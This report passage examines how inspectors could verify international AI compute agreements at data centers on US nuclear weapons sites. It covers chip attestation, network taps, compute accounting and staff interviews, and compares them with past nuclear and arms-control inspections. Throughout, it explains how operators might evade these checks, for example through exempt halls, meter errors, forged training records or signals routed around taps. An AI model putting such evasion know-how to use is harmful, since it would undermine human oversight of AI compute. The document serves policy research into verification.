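The chips could record their own work. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of each job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let an inspector's program examine the record or the AI model without showing either to the inspector. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what chips do. Inspectors would still need to check a random sample of chips for tampering, unless the chips were tamper-proof.

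But they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies in 2024. In an agreement between rival governments, the company that designed or made the chips might also help one side cheat. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

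Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing between machines, so inspectors can compare it with the declared work without relying on the operator's chips. Taps between individual chips would capture the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the server to fit them. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. Even there, the traffic could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep samples or process the data as it passed. Inspectors would then need to prove from this data that a cluster did only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

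Inspectors could instead combine power sensors with reruns of some of the computing. A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Inspectors could pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them on a computer they trust and check whether they get the same result. For a model that answers questions, they could rerun a sample of its prompts. A developer might cheat by forging records of training that never happened or by joining pieces of different runs. Further tests can catch some known forgeries, for example by requiring the developer to use the training data in a random order it did not choose. Researchers have tried these defenses only in limited experiments.

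Reruns can show that declared work is genuine but not that there was no other work. For that, inspectors need compute accounting, which compares the declared work with everything the chips could have done. One version counts how many hours the chips were running and then estimates how many the declared work needed:

*chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per chip-hour × utilization)*

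Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves on useful work. Suppose a hall has 10,000 chips and runs them for 100 hours, which makes 1 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and inspectors assume 50 percent utilization. A declared training run of 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations then accounts for 800,000 chip-hours. The other 200,000 could keep 2,000 chips busy with something else for all 100 hours.

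The estimate depends heavily on utilization, which can range from under 1 percent to about 90 percent. If the operator actually reached 60 percent in this example, the declared run needed only about 667,000 chip-hours, and the inspectors would have credited it with 133,000 too many. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high utilization to make it harder to hide computing in that surplus, but an honest operator with inefficient software might then appear to be cheating. Inspectors could also check whether the pattern of power use matched the declared job, but a cheat might be able to imitate the pattern, and nobody yet knows how well.

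### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programs rely on how hard it is for many people to keep the same secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. If everyone stayed for the same length of time, the employer could not tell who had reported a violation. Interviewers could also look for inconsistencies in employees' accounts of the declared work. Governments would also keep spying, which Baker and colleagues count as a separate way to detect violations.

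These methods could start quickly and without anyone entering the data center, but they may work less well on a weapons site. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could limit a violation to a few well-vetted people under surveillance, and such people would be easier to find at a site that already employs cleared staff. Anyone who knew about classified work next door might also reveal it by mistake, so the host would want to agree on the questions in advance. Uncleared commercial staff would be easier to interview because they should know less about that work.

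The table shows how each method would apply to a data center on a nuclear weapons site. Its entries on visits and nearby secrets are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | Must someone enter? | How often | Nearby secret it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Yes | For the first count, then for random checks and to read the cameras | People and cargo at shared doors and docks |
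| Design checks | Yes | At several stages of construction and after major changes | Tunnels, cables and alarms serving classified buildings |
| On-chip security features | Occasionally | Random checks for tampering | Little, unless classified users share the chips |
| Network taps | Yes | For installation and random checks, with constant guarding | Traffic from classified users on the same network |
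| Power sensors and reruns | Yes | To install, inspect and read the sensors | Power use of a classified plant on the same supply |
| Staff interviews | No | At agreed intervals | What staff know about work next door |
| Whistleblower programs | No | Regular staff visits to an outside office | What staff know about work next door |
| Satellites | No | Whenever a satellite passes | Nothing they could not already photograph |

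### Newer systems still need people on site

Work in 2026 has concentrated on equipment that engineers could add to existing data centers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one such design, which assumes that two rival governments will never trust each other's chips. For a model answering questions, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the answer leaves through the same network link.
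2. A tap on the link converts the traffic into hashes, cryptographic commitments like those Harack and colleagues propose, and sends only these to the inspectors.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it.
4. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching traffic into a sealed audit environment in the same data center.
5. Separate computers there, trusted by the operator, the inspectors and a third party, rerun the work and compare results.
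6. If the computers agree, they release a brief verdict.

The audit environment would do much the same job as an information barrier in nuclear inspection, which shows inspectors an agreed answer and hides the underlying measurement. The operator could also check every outgoing message to make sure the inspectors' equipment was not sending out secrets. The author thinks governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1 percent.

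In theory, the design protects models and customer data well, but it does little to reduce inspectors' need for physical access. They would have to check that installers had wired the taps correctly and that no other cable bypassed them. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor the perimeter, the cables to the taps, who entered the data center and which devices they touched. Inspectors would also check random samples of the optical parts and might need to take some to a laboratory at short notice.

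Much of this would be awkward beside a classified building. The design includes sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals, in case the operator tries to send data around the taps. Equipment next door could set off false alarms. Inspectors would receive only an alarm, which limits what they could learn, but security officials would still have to allow a rival's receivers near classified work. The paper also suggests using radio noise to block hidden signals, and at a weapons site somebody would have to make sure that the noise did not interfere with alarms or guards' radios.

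Power cables pose a similar problem because they can carry hidden data. Inspectors would want filters on the cables to block signals between the operator and the chips. If the same cables served a classified building, its security officials would want to examine any filter before letting a foreign government install it.

### What an exempt hall could hold

Inspectors' equipment is no use in a hall they cannot enter. Three calculations for the 1.8-gigawatt campus planned at Paducah show how large the resulting gap in inspection could be. All three are based on an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, networking and other equipment. At that rate the campus could run about 900,000 chips.

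**Sampling.** Suppose that 1 percent of racks are misdeclared, inspectors choose racks at random, and every check of a misdeclared rack exposes it. The chance that a single check finds nothing is 0.99. The chance that 300 checks find at least one misdeclared rack is therefore:

*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent*

Random sampling is attractive because the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the campus. If racks hold equal numbers of chips, 1 percent of this campus would be 9,000 chips, a large-scale violation by Baker and colleagues' definition. With 300 checks, inspectors would have only about a 26 percent chance of finding a misdeclared 0.1 percent, or 900 chips, and they would need about 3,000 checks to bring that chance back to 95 percent.

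These figures apply only to racks that inspectors are allowed to choose. If the operator put every misdeclared rack in an exempt hall, no number of checks elsewhere would find one. Harsher penalties would not help. *A system overview* relies on the standard computer security idea that a cheat who wants to stay hidden will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is zero, the product is zero however severe the penalty.

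**Exemption.** If an agreement exempted 5 percent of the campus's power, the exempt hall could use 90 megawatts:

*90,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 45,000 chips*

If each chip needed 3 kilowatts, the hall could run only 30,000. The number would be the same if computing equipment received only 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts, as the project's partners suggest, and the 2 kilowatts per chip covered that equipment alone. In either case, a 5 percent exemption would allow well over the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to detect.

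The hall could also finish a violation quickly. Suppose the forbidden work would take 5,000 chips 90 days, or 450,000 chip-days. If the work could be divided evenly, 45,000 chips would finish it in ten days. Monthly visits might catch the work on the smaller cluster, but the larger one could start and finish between visits. Baker and colleagues note that most methods can detect violations faster if the parties pay for more frequent checks, with the cost rising roughly in proportion, but this wouldn't help in a hall where the agreement allowed no checks.

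Baker and colleagues say, however, that a practical threshold might be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips, because leading developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025. An agreement meant only to stop the largest training runs might exempt one hall of 45,000 chips, as long as the hall could not be linked to other exempt halls. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could not exempt such a hall, because it covers clusters larger than 16 H100s.

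**Metering.** Inspectors could let every hall stay open and still miss a large number of chips if they relied on a single power meter. Suppose the meter reads 2 percent too low. It would miss 36 megawatts:

*36,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 18,000 chips*

The 2 percent figure is only an example, and many smaller meters could together be much more accurate. If 10,000 meters each covered an equal load and had independent errors of about 2 percent, the errors would largely cancel, leaving an error of about 0.02 percent in the total, or roughly 180 chips. Errors from a flaw shared by all the meters would not cancel, though, and a cheat would look for such a flaw. Inspectors would also face the larger uncertainty of converting power into computing.

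Baker and colleagues say that keeping the margin of error small could require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, though fewer would be enough if the parties accepted more uncertainty. One per chip could mean 900,000 devices on this campus. Security officials would have to choose between having that much foreign-approved equipment near their site and accepting a less precise system that might need more visits to settle doubts.

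### Shared power and secret simulations

Metering is even harder if a data center shares its power supply with a classified plant. For example, a line might carry 1.9 gigawatts, of which the operator says 1.8 goes to the AI campus and 0.1 to the plant. If inspectors are not allowed to measure the plant's power, they cannot rule out that the plant uses only half of its declared share. The other 50 megawatts could run 25,000 undeclared chips.

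A meter on the campus's own supply would show how much power the declared halls received, provided inspectors could confirm that no other cable entered them. It would not show whether the classified plant contained chips. Inspectors might be able to settle that by measuring the plant's power use too, but the same figure could reveal how much uranium the plant was enriching or how busy it was.

On-site generation makes outside checks harder too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists putting a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring, because observers watching the grid might not notice the extra demand. Gas generation is planned beside the Paducah campus, so grid data would reveal less about its chips than about those in a data center that bought all its power from a utility. The batteries planned for the site could also smooth out changes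 in demand, so sensors meant to identify different kinds of computing would have to be close to the servers.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They could also compare the measured power with the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building. These are sensible checks, but on a shared site inspectors might have to trace cables and pipes toward buildings they were not allowed to enter.

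Classified work that has nothing to do with AI creates a further gap in the accounts. AI chips can also run physics simulations, and a weapons laboratory might rent some of them for that purpose. Inspectors would see that the chips were busy but could not tell from the declared AI work what they had been doing. In an appendix on this problem, Baker and colleagues propose several solutions:

- The operator could move the work to other kinds of chips.
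- It could do the same task with AI, so that inspectors could use their ordinary AI checks.
- The two sides could develop a check for that particular kind of work, for example by rerunning part of a simulation between two saved points.
- Inspectors could confirm only that the work was not AI, using the code, the movement of data or the way the machines are connected.
- If the work was not sensitive, the operator could simply show it to them.

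For warhead simulations, moving the work to other chips looks the most promising, because it would keep the secret out of the AI accounts. The work would then run more slowly or need a separate machine. US officials would be very unlikely to agree to rerunning a simulation, because that would bring weapons data into contact with equipment that a rival government had helped to design, even if inspectors saw only a yes or no.

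Confirming only that the work was not AI would reveal less, but Baker and colleagues think broad measurements such as power use are too coarse to complete any of the main checks on their own. They also suggest asking whether a declared activity makes sense for the organization doing it. An AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. A company next to a weapons laboratory could give a more believable explanation that inspectors would find harder to disprove.

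### What is ready to use

Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and interviews to provide some assurance with little preparation, though they are unsure how reliable these would be against a determined government. Chip counts and cameras are also ready to use. The methods that would reveal the most about what chips do are less mature. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought that, until researchers made substantial progress, governments could probably get around both on-chip features and external monitoring.

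Some of that work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by the hardware engineering firm Amodo after the July 2026 appeal by AI company employees, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat Lucid's equipment, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo has an interest in promoting the technology, so the outside team's results should be especially useful. Both projects are tiny compared with a campus of 900,000 chips.

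Important parts of the retrofit design are still unbuilt or untested. Its author knows of no finished version of the specialized hardware that would remove hidden messages from network traffic. No one has demonstrated a proposed timing test that would show whether data was in one server's memory or another's. It is also still unclear how to install the taps securely, power them, and produce cheap filters and enclosures in large enough numbers.

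Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for inspectors' computers to handle secret data. Such a proof lets an operator show mathematically that it did a computation correctly without revealing that data. One demonstration took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, through a 13-billion-parameter model. That may be fast enough for checking random samples, but reproducing the exact rounding errors of AI chips inside a proof is still an open problem. Inspectors would still need the taps, because a proof about one job cannot show that the chips did no others.

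Training a model is harder to check than using one to answer questions, because training involves far more traffic between machines and a company might spread it over several data centers. The retrofit design would therefore start with checks on the use of finished models and rely on audits of new ones until training checks are ready. Readers of the draft warned that if the AI programs that screen samples for forbidden uses produced many false alarms, a cheat could hide among them until inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously. The design does not yet specify how the two governments would tell a technical fault from a violation.

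## How inspectors have fared at secret sites

Foreign inspectors or monitors have worked at four of the five sites in the Energy Department's data center plans. The IAEA checked surplus weapons material at Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Portsmouth, and Russian government monitors had access to Portsmouth and Paducah. They saw only what the United States had agreed to show them, and nearly all of it was uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and measure. Other governments have turned inspectors away from secret sites, either to hide a violation or to protect something else.

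### Surplus material at American weapons sites

In September 1993 President Clinton offered to put surplus US military nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. According to *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards*, the agency first inspected highly enriched uranium at Y-12 in September 1994. That December it inspected plutonium at Hanford, a former production site in Washington State. It then inspected Rocky Flats, the plant near Denver that had made the plutonium cores of warheads.

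The inspectors sought only to confirm that the declared material was there and stayed there. They went to particular storage vaults and did not tour weapons production. The host also had a large say in what they saw. *Implementation of IAEA safeguards at the Rocky Flats Environmental Technology Site* reports that site staff chose the storage area and the material, plutonium oxide. Oxide is a powder, so it does not reveal the shape of a warhead part.

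Within these limits, inspections became routine. At one stage the IAEA inspected four American sites every month, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page by DTIRP, the Pentagon program that prepares sites for foreign inspectors. White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, count more than 600 inspections at five Energy Department facilities after 1994. The last one at Y-12 was in April 2009, so the plant received inspectors for more than 14 years while still part of the weapons program.

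The United States paid the IAEA's expenses. Between 1990 and 1993 the agency had selected no American facilities for inspection because it was short of money. According to DTIRP, the main American worry was that inspectors would learn classified and proprietary information, and officials addressed this partly by controlling who came. Staff at Oak Ridge keep a database of approved inspectors and confirm before each visit that the inspector's security checks are up to date.

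Inspection at Savannah River needed more adjustment. In the late 1990s the Energy Department decided to store plutonium from Rocky Flats in K-Area, a closed reactor building inside its own alarmed perimeter. The department planned to make the storage rooms a material access area, its most tightly guarded type of space. *Cost Effective Measures for Meeting International Atomic Energy Agency Requirements* (Smith and Ferris, 2000) describes a plan for about 3,000 drums, each holding about 4.4 kilograms of plutonium. The plan excluded warhead cores, which were to go to Pantex.

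The IAEA would normally have remeasured part of the store every year and taken samples, but safety rules prevented anyone from opening the containers in that building. The negotiators instead arranged for instruments to measure each drum on arrival, and for seals and cameras to show that nobody had touched it since.

Converting former production areas for storage had cost around $3 million, slightly more than half of it solely for the IAEA. At the three other weapons sites, inspection costs had settled at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Smith and Ferris regretted that planning for building changes had not started earlier. They wrote before inspections in K-Area began, and K-Area was still under routine inspection in September 2021.

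All this is good evidence that foreign inspectors can repeatedly enter a heavily guarded building on a weapons site. It is weaker evidence of how the United States would treat inspectors who wanted to see something it had not chosen to show them.

An experiment at Portsmouth from December 1997 to October 1998 tested whether inspectors could follow a working process as well as stored material. *International Safeguards Activities Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes an American proposal for the IAEA to verify the dilution of about 13 metric tons of highly enriched uranium there, with the United States covering at least the agency's extra costs. *Verification experiment on the downblending of high enriched uranium (HEU)* explains that cameras monitored the stations where the uranium entered the process. In *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, Kerr,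 Close and colleagues describe a monitor that measured the enrichment of uranium in two of the plant's pipes. The IAEA used its results to confirm that the dilution had worked, without inspectors having to study the plant's secret diffusion barriers.

### Russian monitors in Ohio and Kentucky

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia would dilute it first, and American power stations would use it as fuel. The United States wanted to check that the uranium came from weapons, and Russia wanted to check that it would not end up in American ones.

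Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) recounts that Russian monitors could visit Portsmouth, which processed Russian uranium until 2001, and then Paducah. Russian officials made seven monitoring visits to American plants between 1996 and 1998, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) by GAO, Congress's audit office. These visits are a closer precedent for inspecting AI sites than the IAEA's inspections are, because the visitors worked for a rival government and the plants used technology that is still secret.

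Americans got more access in return. Between February 1996 and March 1999 they made 50 visits to four plants in Russia's closed nuclear cities, and from August 1996 they also staffed a permanent office at one of the plants. They usually had to give 30 working days' notice of a visit. Russia had not certified the American monitors to work in its plants, so Russian technicians operated the Americans' portable instruments while the monitors watched.

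The shape of the weapons parts was secret. American monitors could measure the uranium through sealed containers when it arrived, but for years they asked without success to watch workers cut the parts into metal chips. The Energy Department suggested covering the parts during cutting, and by 1999 one Russian plant was interested, though the ministry in Moscow had not agreed. Monitors could measure the uranium before and after cutting, and if both measurements showed weapons-grade uranium, they had some assurance about what had happened in between.

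In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger monitoring in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. But about a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia before monitoring began at the plants involved. American officials told GAO that they had accepted this to get the uranium out of Russia quickly.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helped run the monitoring, calls the program "an unqualified success". GAO was more measured, finding that American officials were confident that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium but had no access to the plants where Russia took warheads apart. The equipment that continuously monitored the dilution could not show whether the uranium had come from a weapon.

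### Unannounced visits to centrifuge plants

Centrifuge plants posed a harder problem because inspectors had to go near the secret equipment. A plant that enriched uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs if its owner rearranged the pipes between the centrifuges. Inspectors therefore needed to see the pipes, but owners wanted to hide the centrifuges, whose design would help another country build its own.

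In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge enrichment technology began joint talks with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, on how to inspect enrichment plants. Disagreements, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, had held up a common approach for more than a decade, according to Walker (2017) in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were allies that shared an enrichment business, but by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal for their own plant. The American contribution, *Selection of potential IAEA inspection strategies involving cascade access*, compared different degrees of access to the centrifuge plant planned at Portsmouth.

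On February 4, 1983, the group settled on what it called limited-frequency unannounced access. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, presents this as the best way to make inspections credible while protecting secrets and limiting the burden on operators. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, explain how it works in practice:

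1. Inspectors ask to enter the centrifuge hall, typically within two hours, at times the country cannot predict. They do this between 4 and 14 times a year.
2. They look for undeclared equipment and for changes in the pipes, using albums of reference photographs.
3. They may measure the uranium in the pipes or wipe surfaces to collect particles.
4. The albums stay at the plant, under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national authorities.

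The measurement can be deliberately crude. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* explains that, under the 1983 approach, it needed to show only whether the uranium was below 20 percent enrichment. Inspectors do not need to examine the centrifuges' rotors, bearings or other sensitive parts.

The rules leave some gaps. In some countries, inspectors may be unable to visit at night or on holidays, and operators seldom let them take uranium samples from the hall itself. Durst and colleagues also warn that the IAEA may be unable to meet its objectives if a host tries too hard to conceal its equipment. But the approach established a right to enter a secret hall at two hours' notice, far more access than most governments would offer at a weapons site today.

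### Missile bases and factories

The INF Treaty of 1987 put inspectors at the gates of missile factories. Thirty Americans lived beside a plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked that no banned SS-20 missiles came out, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. The inspectors stayed out of the production halls, so the factories could keep most of their secrets. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses this case to introduce its study of past inspections.

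Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. Inspectors could measure large cargoes and use an X-ray system to tell the two missiles apart. At former SS-20 bases they could also use neutron detectors, because a missile with three warheads gave a different reading from a missile with one.

The START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads first. The treaties limited the number of warheads, and inspectors could still count the covered objects without seeing what they looked like.

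When one country stops reciprocal inspections, the other may stop them too. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount how Russia halted inspections under the last of these treaties, New START, in August 2022. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. The dispute was unrelated to secrets at the missile bases. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on weapons, but neither could send inspectors to check.

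### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for admitting inspectors to sites the host considers sensitive. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of another member's territory, including its military sites. The host cannot simply refuse, but it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them inside the perimeter.

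Once inspectors are inside, the host can manage their access much as it can under the Additional Protocol. It can also ask them to pick a certain number or percentage of buildings at random and enter only those. If the host does not give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question another way.

Random selection could work well for AI halls, because the host could not know which ones to clean up. The delay of four and a half days is a bigger problem. Chemical production can leave traces in pipes and soil that are hard to remove in that time, but an operator could stop a forbidden training run and delete the files much faster.

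Durst and colleagues explain that in nuclear inspections under the Additional Protocol, an enrichment plant must say in advance which access it wants to limit and why. This makes it harder for the host to invent a reason for secrecy when inspectors arrive.

### A box that answers yes or no

The inspections at Y-12 and Rocky Flats avoided material whose form was classified. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the harder problem of inspecting such material in the Trilateral Initiative. The IAEA had to be able to draw its own credible conclusions, while the two governments had to make sure the agency learned nothing about how to design or make a weapon.

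Ordinary instruments would have revealed too much, because the raw readings from a warhead part say something about its design. The experts therefore put an information barrier between the instruments and the inspector. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the questions it had to answer about a closed container:

- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

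The container went into a large box. Detectors inside identified the plutonium from its gamma rays and estimated its mass from its neutrons, and the inspector saw only a green light for yes or a red light for no. The detectors were similar in many ways to standard IAEA equipment, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. American scientists demonstrated a related system to a Russian delegation, and *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that it shut down when anyone tried to breach its information barrier.

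The inspection equipment was harder to trust than to build. If the IAEA supplied it, American or Russian security officials would want to examine it by methods they would not disclose, and the agency would then have to check that they had not tampered with it. If the officials rejected the equipment, they might not explain why or even return it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could do so.

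Political interest ran out before the work was finished. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared that the initiative had done its job, but their scientists continued, demonstrating a prototype in 2009 and testing it into 2010. The prototype satisfied Russian security officials. Nobody has used the system for routine inspections, and the IAEA would still have to authenticate it.

Mayhew concludes that technical work should continue while politicians are not interested, so that it is ready when they are. That seems right, but the prototype also shows that an information barrier may need a very narrow question. The prototype's questions were about an object in a box that stayed the same while the detectors measured it. A question such as "Did these chips train a forbidden model last month?" is about a past activity, and no detector can read the answer from the chips' surface.

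### North Korea and Iraq

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated only a small amount of plutonium. The agency's samples did not fit this account, and satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The waste might have revealed how much plutonium the country had really made. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. The following month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

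The refusal kept the amount of plutonium uncertain. But IAEA investigations had already revealed that North Korea was hiding information about its past production, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes. The agency later returned to Yongbyon at times, but in September 2022 its director general reported that it had not had access there since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

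Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear weapons program close to the open research that the IAEA was inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. An AI agreement that let inspectors into a commercial computing hall on a weapons site but exempted everything around it would allow similar concealment.

After the war, UN inspectors had a Security Council mandate to search much more widely. In 1997 Iraq declared certain presidential sites off limits. The United States threatened air strikes, and in February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad that opened eight of the sites to inspectors. Senior diplomats would accompany them as a concession to Iraqi dignity and security.

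The inspectors visited all eight in March and April 1998 and found no banned weapons. But Iraq had emptied many of the buildings, and no documents or computers were left at the sites outside Baghdad, so the visits proved little about what had been there earlier. Iraq stopped cooperating later that year. The inspectors left in December, before American and British air strikes, and did not return until 2002.

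The memorandum shows that negotiators can get inspectors into even a head of state's palaces when the host country is under enough pressure. But Iraq had weeks to prepare, which would be more than enough time to wipe every disk in a data center.

### Parchin and Fordow

The IAEA visited Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, in 2005 and found nothing unusual in the buildings it chose. It later received information that Iran had installed a large chamber in a building there for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Early in 2012 it asked to see that building, and Iran refused. Over the next few years, satellite images showed demolition, earth-moving and new asphalt around it.

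Iran did not allow sampling until September 2015, as part of the diplomacy around its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. Iranian technicians took the samples while the IAEA watched by camera, and the agency's director general briefly visited the building. In its final assessment that December, the agency said that its information did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose, and that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined verification. Evidence that inspectors could have used was probably destroyed during the delay.

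IAEA inspectors routinely visited Fordow for years, even though Iran had built the enrichment plant inside a mountain at a military site near Qom. Iran told the agency about the plant in September 2009, shortly before Western leaders exposed it publicly, and inspectors first entered the next month. In January 2023 they found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent, well above the 60 percent that Iran had declared.

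The main difference between Fordow and Parchin was that the IAEA had a clearer right to inspect Fordow. Fordow held declared centrifuges and uranium, so it came under ordinary safeguards once Iran had acknowledged it. Parchin had no declared nuclear material, and Iran could argue that a conventional military site was outside the agency's authority. At Savannah River, inspectors would likewise have a clearer right to visit a declared AI hall than to look for an undeclared cluster inside the tritium plant.

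Even when inspectors had a clear right of access, Iran's cooperation depended on its wider interests. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran accepted extensive monitoring in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief, then reduced its compliance after the United States left the deal in 2018 and tightened sanctions. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Fordow, and the next month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Military planners can use what inspectors report about a site, and a host may consider that when it next decides whether to admit them.

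A government may refuse inspection even if it has nothing illegal to hide. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies could make the same objection.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though members have accused each other of serious violations. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may lack proof it is willing to share, or may worry that inspectors would find nothing and so clear the suspect.

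Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. In June 2026, in work that came out of a research event at Uppsala University, they proposed that unusual AI computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to make the accusation. A network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and inspectors would investigate anything suspicious.

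This would remove one political obstacle, but several would remain. Governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an anomaly, and each would want a definition that excluded its own secret projects. Grid data would reveal less about sites with their own power plants, such as the Paducah campus. If an anomaly did trigger an inspection, the host could still turn inspectors away at the gate, although it would be rejecting an agreed procedure rather than a rival's accusation.

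The Uppsala proposal rests partly on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that followed this pattern would send Chinese officials to American sites, where Congress's ban on Chinese visitors to weapons facilities could obstruct their visits. The proposal, however, calls for a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members. It could send inspectors of other nationalities to the most sensitive places, much as the IAEA has done at Y-12.

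### What separated access from refusal

The cases differ in what inspectors could measure, whether the two sides had agreed on a procedure, what the host stood to gain, and whether both sides opened their sites.

| Case | What inspectors could measure | Agreed procedure | Host's interest | Reciprocal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus material at US sites | Uranium and plutonium in storage | Yes | Setting an example to other countries | No |
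| Russian uranium purchase | Uranium before and after each step | Yes, strengthened in 1996 | About $12 billion for Russia | Yes |
| Centrifuge plants | Pipes and enrichment | Yes, after more than a decade | Credible inspections without exposing designs | Same approach for all technology holders |
| INF and START | Missiles and warheads | Yes | Seeing the other side's weapons | Yes |
| Trilateral Initiative | Plutonium in closed containers | Unfinished | Faded by 2002 | Planned |
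| North Korea's waste sites | Chemical traces of plutonium production | Disputed | Hiding past production | No |
| Iraq's presidential sites | Documents and equipment, if still there | Yes, in 1998 | Avoiding air strikes while protecting the regime | No |
| Parchin | Traces of past experiments | Only in 2015 | Avoiding exposure, then relief from sanctions | No |
| Fordow | Centrifuges and uranium | Yes | Changed with sanctions and war | No |

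The host's interest seems to have mattered most. The Trilateral Initiative had something inspectors could measure, reciprocity and most of a procedure, but it stopped when the governments lost interest. The United States opened Y-12 without getting any inspections in return, to show other countries that it was serious about disarmament. Reciprocity is therefore helpful but not essential, though rivals that both fear being cheated would find it hard to do without in an agreement.

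When the two sides had agreed on a procedure in advance, they could argue about details such as a camera or a cover rather than whether inspectors could come at all. Without such a procedure, as at Parchin, the host could use the time spent arguing over access to clean up the site.

The secrecy of a site alone explains very little about whether inspectors got in. They entered Y-12, closed Russian cities and a mountain at an Iranian military site, but failed for years to get into one building at Parchin. This handful of cases supports only limited conclusions. The hosts in the successful ones usually chose what to show, and some of those that refused were hiding violations that would have made them refuse anywhere.

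### Where chips differ from plutonium and missiles

The record is most encouraging for an agreement that only counts chips. A rack of chips is a physical object, like a missile or a drum of plutonium, so the K-Area approach of measuring on arrival, sealing and filming could work for it. Covers could hide whatever else was in the room.

This record is less encouraging for an agreement about how chips are used. Unlike a sealed drum of plutonium in K-Area, a sealed rack of chips can be used between visits, for example to train a model. Inspectors who found the seal unbroken a month later would know that nobody had removed the chips, but they would know almost nothing about how the owner had used them.

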